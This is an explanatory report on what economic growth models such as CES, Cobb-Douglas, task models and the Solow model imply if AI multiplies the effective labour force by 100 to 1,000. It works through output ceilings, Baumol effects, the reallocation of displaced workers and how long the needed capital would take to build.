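# Multiplying the labour force by 100 to 1,000: what growth models can and cannot tell us

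## What it would mean to multiply the labour force by 100 or 1,000

Economic growth models are small sets of equations that link an economy's output to its workers, machines, buildings and technology. Economists built them to explain the past two centuries or so, in which output per person in rich countries has grown at a fairly steady rate, about 2 percent a year in the United States. If AI systems can do people's work, the labour available to an economy could rise a hundredfold or a thousandfold, which is far outside that experience. Economists can still use the equations to calculate the effect of such an increase, but it is harder to tell whether the result is believable.

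### Where the multiples come from

The human labour force grows slowly, and money does little to speed it up, because parents decide how many children to have and a child takes about two decades to become a worker. A firm that wants more machines can order them, and if AI could do a person's job, a firm could order labour too. In Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu, then associate director of the research institute Epoch AI, described the resulting loop, in which output buys chips, the chips run more AI workers, and those workers add to output.

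The thousandfold figure appears in *The Great Inflection?*, a written debate from 2023 between the economist Matt Clancy and Besiroglu. Besiroglu supposed that AI had put 1,000 times more cognitive effort into research and development. In a footnote, he called the number illustrative and claimed no confidence in it, though he thought it plausible given the trends in hardware and software. The figure is therefore not the result of a calculation, and it refers to research effort, which is much smaller than the whole labour force.

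Epoch AI has since tried to count digital workers. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, from October 2025, estimates that OpenAI's model GPT-5 was producing around 19 trillion tokens a day. Tokens are the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 of them, so GPT-5's daily output would equal 80 million digital workers. But GPT-5 often uses more tokens than a person would for the same work. On software tasks that the evaluation group METR had timed, it used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for an hour of human work, which lowers the count to between 2.4 million and 24 million. Epoch AI blended the two methods and arrived at 7 million, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The top of that interval is about 750 times the bottom, so the uncertainty in the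 count is about as large as the labour-force multiples this report considers.

A stock of chips that would barely enlarge the labour force as a whole can multiply the workforce of a single field by 100 to 1,000. Roughly 3.5 billion people work worldwide, so the 7 million digital workers would add 0.2 percent. The leading AI companies together employ about 10,000 people, by Epoch AI's rough count. If all 7 million digital workers went into AI research, that workforce would grow 700-fold, at least on the tasks that GPT-5 could do.

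The stock has grown since. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* includes an October 2026 estimate by Jason Li that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once on the most capable models, or billions on efficient open ones. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own. It can run day and night, about four times a forty-hour week, so 171 million agents, the upper estimate, might do the work of some 700 million workers, a fifth of the world's workforce.

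A hundredfold rise in the world's labour would require about 350 billion workers. That is 50,000 times Epoch AI's figure of 7 million, or between 15 and 16 doublings. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is doubling every nine months. At that pace, a 50,000-fold increase would take just under twelve years, and a thousandfold rise in labour would take another two and a half. This projection only extends the current trend, and chip factories, power supply and investment may all fail to keep up. Still, it explains why people who follow chip production take the multiples seriously. The capacity to run agents has grown even faster, 4.6 times in a year, because the hardware for running them has improved while the number of chips has grown.

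### Four things "a hundred times the labour" can mean

Effective labour is the total work that people and AI systems can do, measured by the number of present-day workers needed to do it. It could rise a hundredfold in quite different worlds.

Multiplying the labour force could mean adding workers who each work at the ordinary human pace. A hundred workers can answer a hundred telephones at once, but they cannot shorten a sequence of steps in which each step depends on the one before, and much work is sequential in this way. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Trammell (2026) gives the example of a robot factory whose productivity would not double in ten minutes, however many of today's engineers worked on it with today's tools.

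Faster workers could also multiply the labour force. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of AI development, projects that one leading company will run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6 percent of its computing power. Those copies would do as much thinking as 50 million workers at human speed, before any allowance for skill. But each copy could finish a year's worth of thinking in about a week, which no number of ordinary workers can do if each step depends on the one before. It would still have to wait for physical processes, such as concrete setting.

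Better workers can contribute something that more workers can't, since for some operations one surgeon is worth more than any number of first-aiders. Variety matters too. Trammell observes that copies of one AI model share the same biases, and that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. Measuring the labour force in present-day workers also starts to fail here, since no number of them equals a system that does something no person can do.

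The hundredfold increase may also apply only to some tasks. Epoch AI's 7 million digital workers are all limited in this way, because GPT-5 could not do everything a human employee does. Besiroglu guessed that if three-quarters of all tasks were automated, it might take ten times as many digital workers to match the effect of doubling every human input. The economists Moll and Imas (2026) argue in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* that AI differs from adding a million new workers to the economy. One of their conditions for very fast growth is that automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.

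A growth model with a single symbol for labour does not capture these distinctions. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the theory, Trammell and Korinek (2023) use the standard expression for effective labour, B × L, where L is the number of workers and B measures how much technology lets each of them do. A hundredfold increase in effective labour then gives the same output whether it comes from 100 times as many workers, a hundredfold rise in B, or a tenfold rise in both. To represent workers who can do only some tasks, a model has to list the tasks separately. With a single L, the modeller must decide beforehand how many full workers these partial ones count as.

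There are decent reasons for the shortcut, since statisticians also have to add up the work of surgeons and first-aiders, and they use wages to convert between the two. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, the US agency that measures employment and productivity, groups hours of work by age, education and sex, and weights each group by its share of the total wage bill. This works tolerably well when the groups work side by side in proportions that change slowly. But nobody has observed what an hour of human work would earn alongside a hundred hours of AI work, so there is no wage data to base the conversion on at that ratio.

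### The production function in small numbers

A production function is a formula that gives output from the amounts of labour, capital and technology used. Its simplest form is Y = F(K, L), where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, equipment) and L is labour. For example, an economy with 100 workers and 100 machines might produce 100 units of output a year.

Doubling both workers and machines should double output, from 100 to 200, because people can always set up a second copy of what they already have. Economists call this constant returns to scale. The argument works for bakeries and car plants but not for research, because a second team that finds the same idea adds nothing. Economists therefore use a separate formula for research, called the idea production function.

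Now suppose that workers receive 60 of the 100 units and the owners of machines receive 40. These proportions are called factor shares. For the world as a whole, Besiroglu puts labour's share at 65 to 70 percent. In a competitive market, a worker earns roughly what one more worker would add to output, which is called the marginal product of labour. If a firm paid less, a rival would outbid it, and no firm would go on paying more. Sixty units shared among 100 workers is a wage of 0.6 units, so adding one worker, or 1 percent more labour, raises output by about 0.6 units, or 0.6 percent. Economists can therefore use income statistics to estimate what the next worker would add, but those statistics don't show what the ten-thousandth would add.

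If the number of machines stays at 100 while workers keep arriving, each new worker adds less output than the last, which economists call diminishing returns. The most common textbook formula is the Cobb-Douglas function, which here takes the form Y = K^0.4 × L^0.6. Under this formula, a second hundred workers raise output from 100 to 152, a third hundred to 193 and a fourth to 230.

How fast the returns diminish depends on how easily workers can replace machines, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If the price of labour relative to capital falls by 1 percent, firms use σ percent more labour relative to capital. Left and right shoes have a σ of zero, because people buy them in pairs whatever their relative price. If σ is infinite, buyers use only the cheaper input. Inputs are called complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

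The CES function (for "constant elasticity of substitution") allows any value of σ, as long as it stays the same throughout. Trammell and Korinek write it as Y = [(AK)^ρ + (BL)^ρ]^(1/ρ), where A does for capital what B does for labour and ρ is another way of writing σ, with σ = 1/(1 − ρ). Cobb-Douglas is the case σ = 1. Starting from the same small economy, with the same 60 percent labour share and still only 100 machines, three values of σ give these results:

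| σ | Output with 10 percent more workers | Output with twice the workers | Labour's share after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 105.8 | 143 | 43 percent |
| 1 | 105.9 | 152 | 60 percent |
| 2 | 105.9 | 156 | 68 percent |

With 10 percent more workers, output in the three economies is so similar that a statistician with ordinary, noisy data could not tell them apart. When the workforce doubles, the gap is 13 units, and it widens as more workers are added. The income shares in the last column are more useful because they change visibly even where output hardly differs. Much of what economists know about σ comes from observing prices and shares.

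Trammell and Korinek also note that σ need not be constant. It may be high when labour is abundant relative to capital and low otherwise, or the reverse. They still assume a constant σ as a reasonable starting point, which it probably is for ordinary changes.

### Growth accounting

Economists use the same shares to estimate how much each input contributed to past growth, a method called growth accounting. Suppose output grew by 3 percent in a year when labour grew by 1 percent and capital by 2 percent. With shares of 60 percent for labour and 40 percent for capital, labour accounts for 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 percentage points of growth and capital for 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. The remaining 1.6 points are growth in total factor productivity (TFP), which includes the effects of new technology and better management, as well as any errors in measuring labour and capital.

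Real figures are similar. For American private business in 2024, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2025) put output growth at 3.0 percent, growth in combined inputs at 1.4 percent and TFP growth at 1.5 percent, with the 0.1-point gap due to rounding. For private nonfarm business in 2025, the Bureau's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) has output up 2.6 percent, labour up 1.1 percent, capital up 2.7 percent and TFP up 0.8 percent. These figures imply a weight on labour of a little above 60 percent.

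AI workers fit awkwardly into such accounts. The Bureau's labour series covers the hours of persons, so an AI agent adds nothing to it, even if it does most of someone's job. Chips and software count as capital, and any output they add beyond capital's calculated contribution is included in TFP. Effective labour could in principle rise a hundredfold while measured labour stayed the same. If a model's L includes AI workers, it is therefore not directly comparable with the published series.

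### Levels, growth rates and doublings

Growth rates express large changes as small numbers, so people easily misjudge them. Moll and Imas recommend first asking how much richer a country will be in fifteen years, then working out the yearly rate. A country that becomes twice as rich in that time grows 4.7 percent a year, more than double the recent American rate. One that becomes ten times as rich grows 16.6 percent a year, and after another fifteen years at that rate it would be a hundred times as rich as it was at the start.

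| Multiple | Doublings | Yearly growth if it takes 15 years | Yearly growth if it takes 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4.7 percent | 2.3 percent |
| 10 | 3.3 | 16.6 percent | 8.0 percent |
| 100 | 6.6 | 35.9 percent | 16.6 percent |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 58.5 percent | 25.9 percent |

The arithmetic is the same for labour as for output, but multiplying labour by 100 multiplies output by 100 only if the other inputs grow by the same factor, or if labour can produce without them.

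It also matters whether the faster growth lasts. Imagine two countries that both grow by 16.6 percent a year for fifteen years and end up ten times as rich. One then drops back to 2 percent growth and, thirty years after the start, is about 13 times as rich as it was, while the other keeps growing at 16.6 percent and is 100 times as rich. Economists call the first case a level effect, a one-time rise in output, and the second a growth effect, a lasting rise in the growth rate. The two countries' output statistics would be identical for the first fifteen years, so a decade of such growth would not by itself show which effect was occurring.

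Applying a growth model to a hundredfold rise in labour means extrapolating far beyond the data behind it. American labour input grew by 1.1 percent in 2025. At that rate it would double in 63 years, and a hundredfold rise, or 6.6 doublings, would take about 420 years. An economist who estimates σ from forty years of such growth has data on a rise of only about half. Clancy made this kind of objection to Besiroglu, arguing that a simplification that is harmless in the setting a model was made for may cause serious problems outside it.

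A formula can still hold far outside the range of data it was fitted to. The argument for constant returns is that copying all the inputs also copies the output, and this holds for the hundredth copy as well as the second, as long as there is enough land and ore. A constant σ is a convenient assumption that has fitted modest changes reasonably well, but it has no comparable argument behind it. How much to trust each part of a growth model at a hundredfold increase therefore depends on whether anything besides past fit supports it.

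### The kinds of evidence

Four kinds of evidence bear on this, each with a different weakness. Theory gives exact answers for any multiple, but they depend on a production function that nobody has checked at such large multiples. The record of research effort is more relevant because the number of researchers has risen a great deal over the past century, but it rose over decades and the researchers were human. Statistical estimates of σ come from actual firms and countries, but almost always from small changes. There are also a few historical cases in which one input jumped or multiplied many times over, though something else usually changed at the same time.

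Simulations combine these pieces. Modellers calibrate them by choosing parameters that reproduce selected facts from past data, then run them under conditions where those facts may no longer hold. Experts can consider factors that the equations leave out, such as regulation or human reluctance, but their experience comes from economies where labour grew by about 1 percent a year.

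## Theory: output when workers multiply and machines do not

The simplest way to put a hundredfold workforce into a growth model is to raise L, the amount of labour, and hold technology and the stock of machines, buildings and vehicles at today's levels. AI workers don't quite meet this condition because they run on chips, which are capital. The calculation therefore counts those chips as part of the workforce and holds the rest of the capital stock fixed. The result applies to the period before anyone has built anything for the new workers to use.

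### Four functions that agree today

It helps to count every quantity in multiples of its present amount, so that Y, K and L all start at 1 and a hundredfold workforce is L = 100. The Cobb-Douglas function keeps its earlier form, Y = K^0.4 × L^0.6, and the CES function becomes

Y = [0.4 × K^ρ + 0.6 × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The weights 0.4 and 0.6 replace the technology terms A and B. They make every version of the formula reproduce today's output and a labour share of 60 percent. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same share.

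Since K stays at 1, the formula simplifies to Y = [0.4 + 0.6 × L^ρ]^(1/ρ). If σ = 0.5, then ρ = −1. With a hundredfold workforce, the labour term is 0.6/100 = 0.006, the bracket is 0.406, and output is 1/0.406, or 2.46 times today's. The same steps give the rest of the table, in which every entry after the first column of results is a multiple of today's output.

| σ | 10 percent more labour | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Ceiling |
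|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | up 5.6 percent | 1.48 | 1.48 | 1.48 | 1.48 |
| 0.5 | up 5.8 percent | 2.17 | 2.46 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | up 5.9 percent | 4.0 | 16 | 63 | none |
| 1.25 | up 5.9 percent | 4.5 | 25 | 169 | none |

Output growth in the four economies differs by about 0.3 percentage points when labour increases by 10 percent, but with 1,000 times the labour, the last economy produces more than a hundred times as much as the first.

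The reason is that σ enters only as a correction to the shortcut of multiplying the rise in labour by its share of income. The correction grows roughly with the square of the rise, measured in logarithms. A 10 percent rise is 0.095 on that scale and a thousandfold rise is 6.9, about 72 times as much, so the square is more than 5,000 times as large. (The approximation has itself broken down long before then.)

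Korinek and colleagues give an example in which the shortcut still works well. Suppose AI affects 30 percent of the work people do, firms use it for 40 percent of that work, and each use cuts costs by about 36 percent, or 0.45 in logarithms. Multiplying these by labour's share of 0.6 gives 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, a rise of about 3.2 percent in total factor productivity. The full solution of their model gives 2.9 percent. For larger changes they rely on the full solution, which requires choosing a value for σ.

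### The ceiling

When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks as L grows. With enough workers the labour term vanishes, leaving Y = 0.4^(1/ρ), which is the same as

Y = (1/0.4)^(σ/(1−σ)).

No further increase in labour can raise output above this value. The case σ = 0.5 follows the same arithmetic as travel time. Suppose a trip takes ten hours, six by train and four by bus. If the train becomes a thousand times faster, the trip still takes a little over four hours, so it is about 2.5 times as fast, and an infinitely fast train would hardly improve on that. Labour's 60 percent share of income corresponds to the six hours on the train.

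When output has a ceiling, it makes little difference whether AI multiplies the workforce by 100 or by 1,000. At σ = 0.3, even a tenfold increase brings output within half a percent of the ceiling. Under Cobb-Douglas, output has no ceiling, and each tenfold increase in labour multiplies it by four.

An elasticity below 1 does not always mean a tight limit, though, because the exponent σ/(1 − σ) rises steeply as σ approaches 1. At σ = 0.7 the ceiling is about 8.5 times today's output. At σ = 0.9 it is about 3,800 times, and a thousandfold workforce would produce 33 times today's output. Predicting output therefore requires knowing how strongly labour and capital complement each other, not just that they do.

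When σ is above 1, neither input is essential. With σ = 1.25, the formula gives about 8 percent of today's output with no machines and about 1 percent with machines but no people. The no-machines result helps in judging how plausible the 169-fold increase in the bottom row of the table is, since both come from the same formula.

How plausible the other rows are depends partly on what "fixed" capital means. A delivery van carries no more parcels with 1,000 drivers than with the four or so who could keep it on the road day and night. If machines keep their present form, a low ceiling seems about right. But a huge workforce could also rebuild equipment to suit abundant labour, or schedule its use better, and the same value of capital would then support much more output. Industries also differ in how easily labour can replace capital, and a single σ for the whole economy averages over them. As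 the flexible industries expand, the inflexible ones increasingly limit total output, so the average could fall even if it started high.

Wages are another check. In these functions the marginal product of labour, and so the competitive wage, is (Y/L)^(1/σ) times today's. With a hundredfold workforce, the wage falls to 33 percent of today's at σ = 1.25, to 16 percent under Cobb-Douglas, and to 0.06 percent at σ = 0.5. An AI worker that adds so little may not cover the cost of its electricity. If σ is low and capital is fixed, firms would leave most of the hundredfold workforce switched off, and the multiple would describe only the workforce they could run. The return on each machine would rise about sixfold at σ = 0.5 and sixteenfold under Cobb-Douglas, which would give firms a strong reason to build more machines.

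### From one kind of labour to many tasks

The table treats all labour as one input, but AI systems may multiply some kinds of work and not others. Economists handle this with a task model, which splits production into many tasks, such as drafting a contract, wiring a house or checking a delivery, and combines them with a CES formula. In the task model in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), people and machines are perfect substitutes within each task, so firms use whichever is cheaper. Tasks are hard to substitute for one another, and Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution between them at 0.3.

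This σ measures how easily one task substitutes for another, whereas the σ in the table measured how easily labour as a whole replaces capital as a whole. When wages rise relative to the cost of machines, firms use more of what their machines make and also transfer some tasks from people to machines. Because this transfer makes it easier to replace labour with capital, Jones and Tonetti regard the elasticity between labour and capital as an upper bound on the elasticity between tasks. A labour-capital elasticity of 0.5 is therefore compatible with a task elasticity of 0.3.

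With an elasticity below 1, every task is essential. Economists call such tasks weak links, because the scarcest one limits total output however plentiful the others become. If software could read every medical scan instantly, a hospital could still examine no more patients than its staff could move through the scanners. The idea is also called the O-ring theory, after an example retold on the blog Conversable Economist. The space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986 because its rubber seals, the O-rings, had turned brittle in the cold, and the quality of every other part could not make up for them. The economist Charles Jones, in his slides on weak links, gives supply-chain examples, including the shortages of the Covid-19 pandemic and chip factories' dependence on machines from the Dutch firm ASML.

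Computing has tested this idea on a large scale. According to *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which one to invert.

### Baumol effects

As one task becomes abundant, its price falls. If buyers can't easily use it in place of other things, they buy somewhat more of it but spend less on it in total, and its share of the economy shrinks. Spending then shifts to whatever has stayed scarce, so growth depends less and less on the activities that improve fastest. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in 1967.

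Suppose that, in the CES formula, σ is 0.5 and a task accounts for 2 percent of the economy. If the task's output rises a hundredfold while all other tasks stay the same, its share falls to about 0.02 percent and total output rises by 2 percent. Any further improvement in that task would add almost nothing to total output.

American data on computers fit the pattern. Jones and Tonetti report that the share of business income going to computers and related equipment rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the internet boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though computing power has grown enormously. Farming's share of American output has also shrunk, to 1 or 2 percent. But this is weaker evidence about σ, because richer households spend a smaller share of their income on food whatever food costs.

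Epoch AI, in a newsletter analysis of automating remote work, cites British textiles during the Industrial Revolution as an exception. Power looms and spinning machines made cloth far cheaper, yet the industry's share of the economy grew. Buyers found many uses for cheap cloth, and British mills could also sell to the rest of the world, whereas the world economy as a whole has no outside buyers. A task's share can therefore rise at first and fall later, and a modeller who observes only the first stage would conclude that σ is above 1.

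Baumol effects can also keep growth steady as automation spreads. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones work through an example in which firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. Machines end up doing nearly everything, yet the economy grows at a stable rate and labour still receives about two-thirds of income, because the few tasks left to people are scarce and expensive while the automated ones are cheap.

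### Making some tasks infinitely productive

Jones and Tonetti use the task model to calculate the most that AI could add to output by taking over a given set of tasks. They do this by assuming that productivity in those tasks becomes infinite.

The derivation takes three steps. First, sort all tasks into a group that AI will take over, with a share s of today's GDP, and a group that stays the same, with a share of 1 − s. In a CES function, each group's share of GDP equals its share of the sum inside the bracket. With today's output set at 1, that gives

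1 = (1 − s) + s.

Second, let output in the first group go to infinity. Because ρ is negative, its term goes to zero, exactly as the labour term did in the ceiling calculation. What remains is Y^ρ = 1 − s. Third, solve for output:

Y = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

The ceiling in the previous table is the special case where AI takes over all of labour's work, with s = 0.6. When s is small, the gain is about s × σ/(1 − σ), which equals the tasks' share of GDP at σ = 0.5 and less than half that share at σ = 0.3.

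Software makes up about 2 percent of American GDP by Jones and Tonetti's measure, so infinitely productive software would raise GDP by about 2 percent at σ = 0.5 and by 0.9 percent at σ = 0.3. Their measure is the size of the publishing industry, which includes software companies but leaves out the programmers who work for banks and car makers. Counting them would give a larger gain, but even a 6 percent share would raise GDP by only about 6 percent at σ = 0.5.

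The second example covers all cognitive work, defined as anything a remote worker could do at a computer. Jones and Tonetti put labour's share at two-thirds here and assume that half of it pays for cognitive tasks, so s is one third. At σ = 0.3 the formula gives 1.5^(0.3/0.7) = 1.19, a gain of 19 percent from unlimited cognitive work. At σ = 0.5 the gain is 50 percent, and at σ = 0.75 output more than triples.

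In this model, assuming an infinite increase in cognitive output rather than a hundredfold one makes very little difference. At σ = 0.5, a hundredfold increase raises GDP by 49.3 percent, a thousandfold increase by 49.9 percent, and an infinite one by 50 percent. The gains are small because of the values of σ and s, so any serious objection has to dispute those values or identify something the formula leaves out.

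### Where the displaced workers go

The formula leaves out the possibility that displaced workers move to other tasks. Jones and Tonetti derive it "assuming no other changes", which means that the number of people in the remaining tasks stays the same. It therefore assumes that everyone who did cognitive work has lost it to AI and does no other work.

Suppose instead that they all move to the other tasks that people still do. In the cognitive example, half of labour's income went to the tasks AI has taken over. If everyone earned the same wage, half of all workers are now free, and the number of people in the remaining labour tasks doubles. Those tasks had a third of GDP, and tasks that machines already did had the other third. The equation becomes

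Y^ρ = (1/3) × 2^ρ + 1/3.

At σ = 0.5 the right-hand side is 1/6 + 1/3 = 1/2, so output doubles instead of rising by half. At σ = 0.3 output rises by 48 percent instead of 19 percent.

| Displaced workers who find other work | Gain in output at σ = 0.3 | Gain in output at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19 percent | 50 percent |
| Half | 39 percent | 80 percent |
| All | 48 percent | 100 percent |

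The improvement from moving workers is largest, in proportion, where tasks are hardest to substitute, because extra workers on the scarce tasks are worth most there. For a small set of tasks, workers who are paid a share s of GDP in their old jobs add about s of GDP in their new ones, whatever σ is, because their wage reflects what they contribute. The total gain is then s/(1 − σ). If the 2 percent of GDP for software were all wages, infinite software would add about 4 percent to GDP at σ = 0.5, compared with 2 percent under the formula that leaves out the move.

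Aghion and colleagues describe the same mechanism in general terms. When tasks are complements, automation concentrates workers on fewer tasks, which acts like an increase in labour. It also spreads a given stock of machines over more tasks, which acts like a loss of capital. Automation raises output only if each automated task has more capital than each human task has labour.

Full reallocation is an upper limit, because the calculation assumes that a former analyst is as good at wiring houses as an electrician and that retraining and job search take no time. Korinek and colleagues include these obstacles in their model, in which displaced cognitive workers have to look for jobs in other occupations and some become unemployed while searching. Assuming no reallocation is also extreme, and less realistic over decades, since farm workers displaced by tractors eventually found other work.

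Epoch AI's analysis of remote work assumes that half of the displaced workers move to other work. It estimates that 34 percent of job tasks can be done remotely, multiplies the number of remote workers by 100 to 1,000, and uses a CES function without capital. Leaving out capital amounts to assuming that machines and buildings grow in proportion to everything else. At σ = 0.5, which Epoch AI considers pessimistic, output about doubles. At σ = 10, output grows more than tenfold, and the formula gives about a 300-fold increase if remote workers multiply by 1,000. Epoch AI favours the high elasticity, based on statistical evidence from the pandemic.

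With capital in the model, the gains from reallocation are soon limited by the existing stock of machines. Even if every labour task, physical as well as cognitive, had unlimited workers, output would rise by only 60 percent at σ = 0.3. Moving all the displaced cognitive workers already achieves 48 of those 60 percentage points. At σ = 0.5, moving them raises output by 100 percent, and unlimited workers in every labour task would raise it by 200 percent, so further automation has more left to add. At σ = 0.3, output depends far more on adding machines for the tasks machines already do than on having robots take over the remaining human jobs.

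*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) raises a more basic objection to the weak-links calculation. It proposes adding digital workers to the model as a third way of doing each task, with a stock that firms can build up by investing in AI. The slow growth of human labour would then no longer hold back any task that those workers could do. Coey also expects firms and researchers to direct innovation at the bottlenecks, because that is where the profits are. In Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas raise productivity across all tasks, with no special effort on the scarce ones. These two changes do not alter the arithmetic for a fixed set of tasks, but they suggest that the set would not stay fixed for long and that s would keep rising.

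### If every task can be automated

As s approaches 1, the formula becomes very sensitive to the remainder, 1 − s. Jones and Tonetti consider an economy in which machines can do 95 percent of tasks with infinite productivity and people will always do the other 5 percent. Output rises by a factor of 20^(σ/(1−σ)), which is 3.6 at σ = 0.3 and 20 at σ = 0.5. The tasks they suggest people might keep include helping a confused patient through the night, running a kindergarten class and rewiring a renovated building.

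Where people work matters here too, and far more than before. In an economy where people had originally done all the tasks, moving everyone into the last 5 percent of tasks would put 20 times as many people there and raise output another 20 times, to 72 times the original level at σ = 0.3 and 400 times at σ = 0.5. This assumes that 20 times as many carers would provide 20 times as much care, which is doubtful, but the gap between 3.6 and 72 is too large to ignore. Either way, the rise is a level effect. Once the automated tasks no longer limit output, it can grow only as fast as people become more numerous or get better at the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti assume that people's productivity within a task improves by 0.5 percent a year.

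If machines take over the last 5 percent too, production needs no workers and the formula reduces to Y = B × K, where B is the output per unit of capital. The usual diminishing returns disappear because extra machines no longer need people to operate them. A hundred times as many machines, in the same proportions as before, produce a hundred times the output for any value of σ.

Growth then feeds on itself, because part of what machines produce becomes more machines. If B also keeps rising as technology improves, the growth rate rises without limit, which Jones and Tonetti call explosive growth. They also consider an intermediate case where people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Growth in that economy can either explode or settle down, depending on how fast the share shrinks.

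It may not be necessary to automate every task. Restrepo (2025) separates bottleneck work, which growth can't do without, from supplementary work, which it can. Once computers can do all the bottleneck work, output grows in proportion to computing power, even if people keep some supplementary jobs. Jones and Tonetti count professional sport among the tasks that machines may never take over, and in their formula it is essential, like every other task. Under Restrepo's distinction it would probably be supplementary, since production of steel and medicine can grow without more football. A short list of jobs that only people can do therefore doesn't establish that output has a ceiling, because growth may not depend on any of them.

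Even an economy without human bottlenecks has other scarce inputs. Conversable Economist points out that AI will not create more land or natural resources. A production function with only capital and labour omits them, which matters little while output grows by 2 or 3 percent a year. At a hundred times today's output, shortages of ore, energy and building sites could limit production, unless better technology reduced the amount needed per unit of output.

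## Theory: the capital a larger workforce needs and how long it takes to build

With the capital stock fixed, a workforce 100 times larger multiplied output by 1.5 to 25, depending on σ. Once the economy has built enough capital for every worker to have as much equipment as a worker has today, constant returns to scale imply that output is 100 times today's, whatever σ is. The remaining question is how long it takes to build that capital.

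Korinek and colleagues set the capital stock at 3.5 years of output. Giving 100 times as many workers the same capital per worker as today therefore means adding capital worth 99 × 3.5, or about 350, years of today's GDP.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, put the American capital stock at $70 trillion and the labour force at 165 million, or about $424,000 of capital per worker. Keeping that ratio with 100 times as many workers would cost nearly $7,000 trillion more. According to Reuters' *AI boom poses new financial stability risks, BIS head says* (2026), industry forecasts have worldwide AI investment growing from about $500 billion to as much as $4 trillion by 2030. At $4 trillion every year, equipping the larger American workforce alone would take more than 1,700 years.

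Dividing the capital needed by today's investment badly overstates how long it takes to build, because the extra workers raise output at once. Part of that extra output becomes new machines, which raise output again.

### The Solow model after labour jumps a hundredfold

The standard tool for following this process is the Solow model, which the American economist Robert Solow published in 1956. Each year the economy invests a fixed fraction s of its output, and a fixed fraction δ of its capital wears out:

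change in K = s × Y − δ × K.

Take a labour share of 0.6, depreciation of 5 percent and saving of 17.5 percent, and leave out population growth and new technology. Before the jump, the economy invests 17.5 percent of a year's output and loses 5 percent of 3.5 years' output, which is the same amount, so it stands still. With output and capital counted in multiples of today's levels, the equation becomes

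change in K = 0.05 × (Y − K).

Capital grows as long as output has multiplied by more than capital has. Growth stops when both reach 100.

Under Cobb-Douglas, output jumps to 15.8 times its initial level on the first day, so capital starts growing at 0.05 × 14.8, or 74 percent a year. At σ = 0.5, output jumps to only 2.5 times its initial level, and capital starts growing at about 7 percent a year. The table shows how both economies grow from there, first with the original saving and then with twice as much.

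| σ and saving rate | At once | After 10 years | After 25 years | After 50 years | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, saving 17.5 percent | 15.8 | 45.4 | 67.7 | 85.5 | 100 |
| 0.5, saving 17.5 percent | 2.5 | 5.0 | 13.3 | 42.5 | 100 |
| 1, saving 35 percent | 15.8 | 68.4 | 105.6 | 135.0 | 159 |
| 0.5, saving 35 percent | 2.5 | 15.1 | 72.7 | 119.0 | 133 |

At today's saving rate, output reaches 50 times its present level after 12 years under Cobb-Douglas and after 56 years at σ = 0.5. Two economists who agree on the long-run level of output can therefore differ by more than 40 years on when it reaches half that level, because they disagree about σ.

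After the initial jump, the Cobb-Douglas economy grows by 11 percent a year for a decade, then slows to less than 1 percent a year between years 25 and 50. The other economy grows by about 7 percent a year for 25 years and by nearly 5 percent for the next 25. Both are level effects, but people living through the second would find it hard to distinguish from a growth effect.

The start is slow at σ = 0.5 because output per machine cannot exceed 2.5 times today's level. With saving at 17.5 percent, this means capital can grow by at most 7.5 percent a year.

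The early years of the Cobb-Douglas path are hard to believe, because the capital stock must grow by 83 percent in the first year and about fourteenfold in ten. For comparison, Erdil and Besiroglu cite China's catch-up, when output grew by around 10 percent a year over a sustained period and by around 15 percent in single years. The Solow model allows much faster building because it treats all output as one good that can be either consumed or invested, so the output of new office workers can become power stations without delay. If capital could grow by no more than 15 percent a year, Cobb-Douglas output would reach 28 times today's level after ten years instead of 45, and 56 times after 25 years instead of 68. The delay is modest because after about 16 years saving would limit capital growth more than the 15 percent cap would.

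Wages recover in the same way. If people and AI workers are interchangeable, the Cobb-Douglas wage rises from 16 percent of today's level to 45 percent after ten years and 68 percent after 25. At σ = 0.5, it is still below 2 percent after 25 years. At the original saving rate, the wage eventually returns to today's level, because each worker again has as much equipment as today. Output is then 100 times higher, and human wages make up 0.6 percent of output.

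### How much would people save?

The lower half of the table shows that after 25 years, the economy with σ = 0.5 that saves 35 percent has overtaken the Cobb-Douglas economy that saves 17.5 percent. The saving rate therefore matters at least as much as σ for output a generation after the jump, although σ gets most of the attention.

A fixed saving rate is the least convincing part of the Solow model here. At σ = 0.5, a unit of capital earns about 69 percent of its value a year before depreciation on the first day, compared with 11 percent today. That return gives people a strong reason to invest. Erdil and Besiroglu add that AI may shift wealth towards people who save a large part of their income. They also say that saving could fall, because people who expect to be far richer soon may want to spend some of that wealth now.

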